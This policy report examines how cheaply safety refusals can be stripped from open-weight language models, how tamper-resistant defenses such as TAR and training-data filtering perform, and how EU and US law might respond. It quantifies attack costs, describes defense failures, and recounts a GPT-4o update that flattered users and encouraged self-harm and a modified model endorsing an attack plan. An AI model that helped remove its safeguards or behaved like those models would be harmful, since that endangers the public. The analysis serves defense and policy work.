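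UK AISI's lower figure comes from short tasks. On these, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. The institute warns that this lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

Kimi K3, tested in July, was well behind the newest closed models at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. Its safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying, so removing refusals would not have closed this gap.

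But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. A year earlier, every model in OpenAI's test, including o3, had scored 0% on simulated networks without hints. The two tests used different networks, so their results aren't directly comparable, and neither included active defenders. Even so, OpenAI's 2025 finding that hacking ability was too weak to worry about can't be assumed to hold for current open models.

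### How much cheap removal matters

OpenAI based its decision mainly on what gpt-oss would add to the models already available. On this view, the low cost of removing refusals matters little as long as each new model offers only slightly more than its open rivals, since an attacker could modify one of those instead. Keeping such a model closed would also sacrifice benefits, because companies can run open models on private data, researchers can study their weights, and defenders can use them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems in 2026.

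The opposing argument is that small additions accumulate and nobody can undo them. From Qwen3-235B to Kimi K2.6, the leading open models in the table gained 5.8 points in total, with no single step larger than 3.4. Each developer could truthfully say that its release changed little. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of risk, so that a series of modest releases doesn't reach a dangerous level without anyone deciding to allow it.

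*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release. In 2025, outside testers found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A test before release can also miss abilities that better tools or more computation bring out later. For example, when Lyptus Research let the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the model could complete hacking tasks more than three times as long.

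The argument about accumulation seems stronger, but it mainly concerns the release of capable models. Cheap removal of refusals matters more in some fields than in others. In biology, gpt-oss refused consistently, so removing its refusals exposed many answers that they had blocked. Developers differ in how much they train models to refuse such questions, and CAISI, the American institute, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. In cybersecurity, current open models hardly refuse at all, and UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

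Using a model for hacking can also cost more than removing its refusals. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, whereas Young's four searches for the best edit of a mid-sized model cost about $7. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the next version, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Removing refusals from a trillion-parameter model might cost a few hundred dollars, which is still less than one such attack.

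A developer can still control when it publishes a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that, by Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 ranked behind only two American models on a test of developing attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws while the developer can still restrict access. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders can act, and a critic quoted by The Next Web points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

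## Models built to resist modification

Removing the refusals of an ordinary open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters usually costs less than $10 in GPU time. Developers can try to raise that cost by building models that need much more training before their behavior changes. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the work expensive.

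Dozens of fine-tuning steps (single updates of the weights) are enough to undo ordinary safety training and most "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. Developers of more resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the most that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps.

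### Training against simulated attacks

One approach is to simulate attacks on a model during training and adjust its weights to resist them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied this method, called TAR, to Llama 3 8B in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They began with an ordinary safeguard. To block knowledge of a dangerous subject, for example, they trained the model until texts about it produced random noise in its internal state. They then ran 750 rounds of simulated attacks. In each round, they fine-tuned a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, measured how much of the blocked ability it had regained, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.

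If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for the change that the simulated attack makes to them, each round tries to reduce

a × R(θ + Δ) + b × K(θ)

where R measures how far the attacked copy has recovered, K measures how much ordinary ability the original has lost, and a and b set the balance between them. Δ itself depends on θ, but tracing that dependence back through 64 training steps would take too much memory and time. TAR therefore treats Δ as fixed, computes the gradient of R at the copy's weights and applies it to the original.

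The choice of R turned out to matter a great deal. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and stayed low afterward, so the attack still worked. TAR instead tries to keep the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token, as measured by the entropy

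H = −Σ<sub>v</sub> p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives log 128,000, or about 11.8. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, entropy stayed near this maximum for the first 200 steps. The training error never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 0.1% for the correct token.

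The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. The results after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Blocked subject | No defense | Best older method, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
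| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR prevented attackers from recovering most of the blocked knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary safety training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

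The averages also overstate how reliable the protection is. Other researchers found that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the training texts. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and found a software fault that had made the test attacks present texts in orders already used in training. With the fault fixed, the protection held for 500 steps but was unpredictable after that.

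When TAR does stop an attack, the attacked model also loses much of its general knowledge. This mainly affects the attacker, but it could also affect an honest user whose training data happens to include some text on the blocked subject. Fine-tuning on economics texts, which were unrelated to the blocked subject, worked normally.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

One way to keep a model from revealing dangerous information is to leave that information out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, so the models differed only in the filtering and the safeguards added afterward.

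The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents that contain fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. The strictest version of the filter deletes all the others. A more selective version uses a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, to choose which of them to delete. In a test on labeled documents, the list alone flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

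The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. The mixed version used the list alone for the first 500 billion tokens and added the classifier for the last 50 billion.

| Test | Unfiltered | List only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Blocked biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

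The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they couldn't compare the possible answers. Their higher multiple-choice scores may partly come from ruling out implausible options. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the answer options alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the blocked subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They ran two attacks with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, withstanding more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't weaken the filtered models' protection, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal state when it processes harmful text.

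Filtering doesn't help when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right text may gain little from the model. A model that can search the web could find such texts itself, though perhaps not very well if it knows little about the field. Human experts search their own field better than other people do, and Casper and colleagues expect the same of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

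Filtering training data also does little to prevent harmful behavior that needs no special knowledge. In tests on models with 1.7 billion parameters, filtering out toxic and harmful text made compliance with harmful requests only slightly harder to restore by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can learn a general willingness to comply from almost any text. Someone could therefore still remove a filtered model's refusals cheaply, but the model would have less dangerous knowledge to reveal.

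It isn't clear how well filtering would work on a leading model. The test models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and knew less biology than other open models of their size. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Information about hacking may be harder to filter out than information about biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

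### What 10,000 steps cost

Full training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, so the longest attack on the filtered models took

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 8.6 hours, which would cost $26 at the H100's rental price of $2.98 an hour. The weights, gradients and optimizer state need 110 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so an H200 could hold them without offloading, though it would probably rent for more than an H100.

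The table converts the other levels of resistance in the same way, for the same model and with the step size used in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, about 33,000 tokens. Many attacks use fewer tokens per step and would need less compute.

| Resistance | Typical of | Time on one GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | Ordinary safety training | 3 minutes | $0.14 |
| 500 steps | TAR, in its developers' tests | 28 minutes | $1.40 |
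| 10,000 steps (300 million tokens) | Filtered training data | 8.6 hours | $26 |

O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. By the computation rules, all four attacks together should take about 29 GPU-hours, so the 17 hours probably cover all four. If they cover only one, that attack would cost about $100.

Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost is consistent with the $26 for fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The time is consistent with a shorter attack or one that uses several GPUs. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes most of a working day on a single H100, but about 17 H100s could finish in half an hour for the same total price.

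A gaming card would also be enough. With LoRA, the frozen weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits, which leaves room on a 32 GB card. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would take 23 to 35 hours, depending on whether the software recomputes activations, and renting the card would cost $18 to $27.

Fine-tuning a model like Kimi K2 on the same number of tokens would cost about $1,200 on the rented server described earlier. This assumes that a much larger model would resist modification for as many tokens, but it may not, because larger models often learn more from each example.

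All these prices could also be too low or too high for the model that O'Brien and colleagues tested. They didn't train beyond 10,000 steps, so full recovery may cost more. They also warn that other attacks might work better than theirs, and recovery would then cost less.

### Why data and skill may matter more

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, software and experience to run 10,000. They think good training text could be the larger obstacle. The collection they used has about 24,500 documents and belongs to a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that comparable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, roughly a thousand times the price of the computation.

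The $200,000 probably overstates the cost of the text, because it also paid for test questions and for work on other subjects. But this collection is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Text that taught a model something truly dangerous would be harder to obtain, and like some of OpenAI's biology training data for gpt-oss, it would probably take expertise to assemble.

Nobody knows how large this barrier is in practice. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort spent on a dataset and the results of training on it is poorly understood. Someone who has the right documents can also put them in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The protection therefore depends mainly on how hard the information is to find and understand.

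For refusals, the data barrier hardly exists, because a few dozen examples or a list of requests can be enough.

### Defenses against weight edits

Refusals are easiest to edit out of a model when they depend on a single direction in its internal state, so a developer can try to make them depend on other internal patterns as well. A method called ReFAT does this by simulating the edit during safety training: the software suppresses the refusal direction, and the model has to learn to refuse without it. This should take little more computation than ordinary safety training.

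A developer could train a decoy into the model to mislead software that removes refusal. The software finds the pattern behind refusal by comparing the model's internal state on harmful and harmless requests. If the model were trained to show a large difference unrelated to refusing, the software would remove the wrong pattern. But anyone who tests the edited model would see that it still refuses, and automated searches already test every version they create.

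Both ideas protect only against editing. An attacker can fine-tune a model without knowing where it stores its refusals, because the gradients determine which weights to change. If a defense made editing impossible but left fine-tuning as easy as before, an attacker could fine-tune the model instead and still pay only a few dollars.

### How current defenses perform under attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses such as TAR and ReFAT. It tests nine kinds of tampering, of which two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal state while it is running. It does not test weight edits of the kind described above.

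Attackers can retry with different settings, so the researchers ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability. In one case, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

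An automatic judge gave each answer to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answer was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify.

The table compares Llama 3 8B with two of its defended versions. Guessing would get about 10% on MMLU-Pro.

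| Version | MMLU-Pro before attack | Harm score, most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | about 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | about 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 18% | 0.76 |

TAR was the only one of the five defenses that clearly lowered the highest harm score, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL slightly reduced the accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. The average harm score afterward was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

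Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models, using the settings each defense's developers recommend. Four of the defenses changed the average harm score by at most 0.04 on two of the three models. Two others lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harm. Several defenses have failed against attacks they were not designed for.

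The defenses did better against weaker attacks. With fine-tuning limited to 64 steps and only 2% of the data harmful, one defense with carefully chosen settings reduced the harm score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that offers hosted fine-tuning and controls how customers train, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore such limits.

Searching for good settings adds little to the attacker's costs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens costs about 10 cents on an H100, so 40 such runs would cost $4, plus the time to load and test each version. TamperBench covers defenses that preserve refusals and doesn't test filtered training data, so it doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' results.

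### What the defenses cost developers

TAR needs a lot of computation for each update but not much in total. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 updates on eight A100s. Each update takes 64 gradient computations for the simulated attack steps, 16 to check the attacked copy of the model (if the software checks it after every fourth step), and one to preserve ordinary ability. That makes about 61,000 gradient computations. At 33,000 tokens each, they would take about 66 hours on one H100 and cost about $200.

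Longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting protection. TAR resisted 500 steps of fine-tuning after training against 64-step attacks, so resisting 10,000 steps might require simulations 20 times as long, at a cost of about $4,000. That ratio may well not hold, but the estimate suggests that computation isn't the main obstacle for a model of this size. The loss of quality is a much bigger problem because it affects every user, including the great majority who never try to remove a safeguard.

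Filtering had no clear effect on general ability, and O'Brien and colleagues put its computation at 0.83% of the total for training. Its share of GPU time looks larger. Training one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or $46,600 at $2.98 an hour. The complete filtering run used 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, at a cost of $8,600. Much of that time probably went to keyword searches, which CPUs can do more cheaply.

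The larger financial risk is a filter that doesn't work. A developer may discover this only after training, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train gpt-oss-120b, repeating that training would cost about $10 million at the same speed and hourly rate. A developer can reduce the risk by testing the filter on smaller models first, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

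## The European Union's one-third rule and other places where law could apply

Known defenses add little to the cost of modifying a model, so a government that wants to limit modified models has to regulate people and companies. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model.

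The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. A modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than "a third of the training compute of the original model."

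Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training took. For them, the Commission substitutes a fixed number:

- If the original model counts as having systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²². The Commission uses 10²³ as its indicator that a model is general-purpose at all.

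The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them. Its policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, says its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, began on August 2, 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third figure, which doesn't seem to have changed since 2025.

### How far below the threshold the usual methods fall

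Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on a million tokens with its weights frozen takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 7.5 million times less. The table shows the same comparison for other cases from earlier sections.

| Modification | FLOP | One third of original training | Times below the threshold |
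|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Llama 3 70B's internal state for an edit, 10,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 billion |
| LoRA on Llama 3 70B, a million tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 million |
| Volkov's removal of Llama 3 70B's refusals | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on a filtered model | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 600 |
| A million dollars of H100 time spent on gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 |

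(Volkov's figure assumes 45 minutes on an A100 at the speed used earlier. O'Brien and colleagues' test model took only about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, so the Commission probably wouldn't count it as general-purpose.)

Even the attacker OpenAI imagined, with a million dollars to spend, would stay under the one-third threshold. Crossing it with Llama 3 70B would take about 1.5 million hours on an H100 and cost $4.3 million, compared with 58 cents for the million-token example.

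The fallback threshold is much lower for this model because its training computation, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the level at which systemic risk is presumed. Someone who couldn't estimate Llama's training computation would face a threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The million-token example still uses only about 1/120,000 of that.

### What the Commission designed the rule to catch

The gap follows from the rule's purpose, which is to determine who has to document a model. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a company trains an open model on trillions of tokens in new languages, the original developer's documents no longer describe the result, and only the company that did the training can update them. The European Commission limits the modifier's duties to the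 modification. It also acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking."

The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat small and large models equally. Training on a given amount of text takes computation in proportion to the number of parameters, so the model's size cancels out. If N is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens in the original training and t the number in the modification, full fine-tuning crosses the threshold when

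6N × t > ⅓ × 6N × T, or t > T/3

With frozen weights, the left side is 4N × t, and the condition becomes t > T/2. Llama 3 would cross the threshold after 5 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning or 7.5 trillion with LoRA. In effect, the rule measures how much new text went into the model, which is sensible for documentation and copyright. That amount is almost unrelated to whether the model still refuses requests, because a few dozen examples can remove refusals.

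An earlier draft would have applied more widely. The version the Commission put out for consultation used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. That much compute costs roughly $6,200 on H100s, so the draft would have covered the million-dollar attacker but not someone who only wanted to remove refusals.

Lowering the threshold further wouldn't help. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 5,000 business examples, the $2 job worked out earlier, takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than twice as much as removing Llama 3 70B's refusals. Any threshold low enough to cover the refusal removal would also cover the business job and most of the ordinary fine-tuning that companies do.

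Computation is only an indicator, and the underlying test includes whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk. Someone could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals does so, however little computation it takes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that computation isn't the only possible trigger and that the Commission doesn't specify whether repeated small modifications add up. But the argument about refusals would probably face resistance, because the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold.

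It also wouldn't cover everyone who modifies a model. Someone counts as a provider only if they place the model on the EU market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A person who modifies a model for private use doesn't supply it to anyone, and a hobbyist who uploads one for free may not be acting commercially.

### The demonstration in Congress

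American lawmakers have approached modified models as a terrorism problem. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes a closed-door session on April 22, 2026, run by NCITE, a counterterrorism research center funded by the Department of Homeland Security. House members typed requests into American and foreign models that had no safeguards, and NCITE concealed the models' names. In a comparison that NCITE gave reporters, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, and a model with edited weights supplied a plan. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said that a model took less than three seconds to answer his question about kidnapping a member of Congress. Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how many of the tools were available off the shelf.

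NCITE (2026) repeated the exercise on September 1, this time for all of Congress. A model answered yes when one staffer asked whether to carry out the attack plan it had just generated.

These sessions were good evidence that modified models comply and are easy to get, but weak evidence of how much the models help an attacker, because the published accounts include no check of whether the answers were correct or went beyond what a web search would find. A model's encouragement can still do harm even if the plan is poor. NCITE's director said she hoped the demonstration would inform new laws, but so far no US bill seems to deal specifically with modified open-weight models.

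### The developer before release

A law could require developers to try removing their own model's refusals before they release the weights, and to publish the results. The developer is easy to identify, has the skill and hardware, and can still decide not to release the model. The test costs only a few dollars for a mid-sized model and perhaps a few hundred for a trillion-parameter one.

Every model would fail a test of whether its refusals can be removed. No model in *TamperBench* withstood the most effective attack, so reporting that result would give regulators no new information. It is more informative to measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A rule could make release depend on that measurement, with restricted access or no release for dangerous models. Someone would then have to decide how much ability is too much, and setting the limit too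 low would keep useful models from researchers, defenders and companies with private data.

The EU already has part of such a rule. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, and an open-source license doesn't exempt them. The European Commission also doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from this class, so the classification doesn't depend on refusals that anyone could remove. The Commission puts duties on those who modify a model on a large scale because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes affect the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider should plan for the removal of refusals, which is easy to foresee, though the Commission doesn't draw this conclusion.

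These duties may not cover many of the models people modify. Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b, at 4.9 × 10²⁴, are both below the 10²⁵ threshold for the presumption, though the Commission can still designate models below it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. A higher threshold would leave more open models outside the stricter duties.

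In the United States, a draft bill from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking an open-weight model is useful only before it is published. The power would also work best against American developers, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish many of the strongest open models. Washington could discourage American companies from using those models, but it couldn't stop a developer in China from publishing them.

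### Sites that host modified models

Most people who want a model without refusals download one that someone else has modified, so a rule for hosting sites would affect more of them than a rule for modifiers. Many uploaders label their models as having no safeguards, so those files are easy to find. A site could remove them, or require users to verify their identity before downloading the most capable ones. The European Commission accepts user verification as a reasonable safety measure for open-source models if it doesn't unfairly discriminate, so a developer could ask for it without losing the Act's open-source exemptions.

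Uploaders would presumably stop using the labels, and the site would then have to test models itself, which is cheap for one model but not for every upload. Uploaders can move files to sites in other countries, and a LoRA adapter is small enough to email in a few pieces. Removal would also affect researchers like Young, who published edited models as part of a study.

Even so, small obstacles may deter people who act on impulse or lack technical skill. But someone who can run an automated search doesn't need a modified copy, because the original model is still available. Hosting rules therefore seem more useful against casual users than against the skilled attackers who worry security agencies most.

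### Companies that rent GPUs or serve models

A GPU rental company knows who pays and how long a job runs, but this information does little to identify customers who are removing a model's safety training. One hour on an H100 provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, five times what the million-token example uses, so a reporting threshold low enough to catch that example would cover almost every customer. The company would have to inspect customers' data to distinguish the removal of refusals from ordinary fine-tuning. Inspection would take away the privacy that many customers rent a whole server to get, and anyone who wanted to avoid it could modify a smaller model on a gaming card. Identity checks on customers who rent large servers might still help investigators after a crime.

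Companies that serve models are better placed because requests and answers pass through their machines. A law could require them to verify customers' identities when they offer a model without refusals, and to act on signs of misuse. Companies that host fine-tuning could test a customer's finished adapter before deploying it. Such rules matter most for the largest models, because few people own a machine that can hold one and most who want to use a modified version depend on a company to run it.

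Some companies openly sell models with reduced safeguards. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a start-up in Palo Alto that launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards on August 31, 2026, the same month that Z.ai released the original. Under the one-third rule, the start-up wouldn't become the model's provider in the EU unless the modification took vastly more computation than such work usually does. It could still have separate duties as the provider of an AI system built on the model. A business with a known address is easy to regulate, but strict rules might push customers toward a service in a more permissive country, and security testers have legitimate reasons to use such models.

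An emergency shutdown also requires a company that is running the model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, adds that the government could restrict a model instead. Such an order would work on a closed model or a hosted copy of an open one. If thousands of people had already downloaded a model, its developer could shut down only its own service.

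### What the user does with the model

Laws against fraud, hacking and planning attacks apply whether or not the offender used a modified model. Enforcing them doesn't require defining a modification or setting a threshold, and it doesn't affect people who modify models for research or to stop them from refusing harmless requests.

The EU recently added a prohibition that works partly this way. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, describes a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate depictions of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to deployers who use a system to create such material, and to anyone who puts a system on the EU market for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, notes that the ban covers providers of general-purpose systems as well as specialized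 apps. Providers have until December 2, 2026, to comply.

This ban applies regardless of the amount of computation used, so a company can't escape it by pointing out that removing the safeguards took only minutes. But it applies to images, video and audio, which most of the language models discussed here don't produce. It is also unclear what counts as a reasonable measure for a developer who publishes weights, since users can remove any safeguards the developer builds in.

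The weakness of relying on conduct is that police usually learn of a crime after someone has attempted it, and a model on a private computer sends no requests that a company could notice and report. A seized computer may still contain the model and saved conversations, so NCITE's description of such use as untraceable even by law enforcement is probably too strong. But investigators first need another reason to seize the computer.
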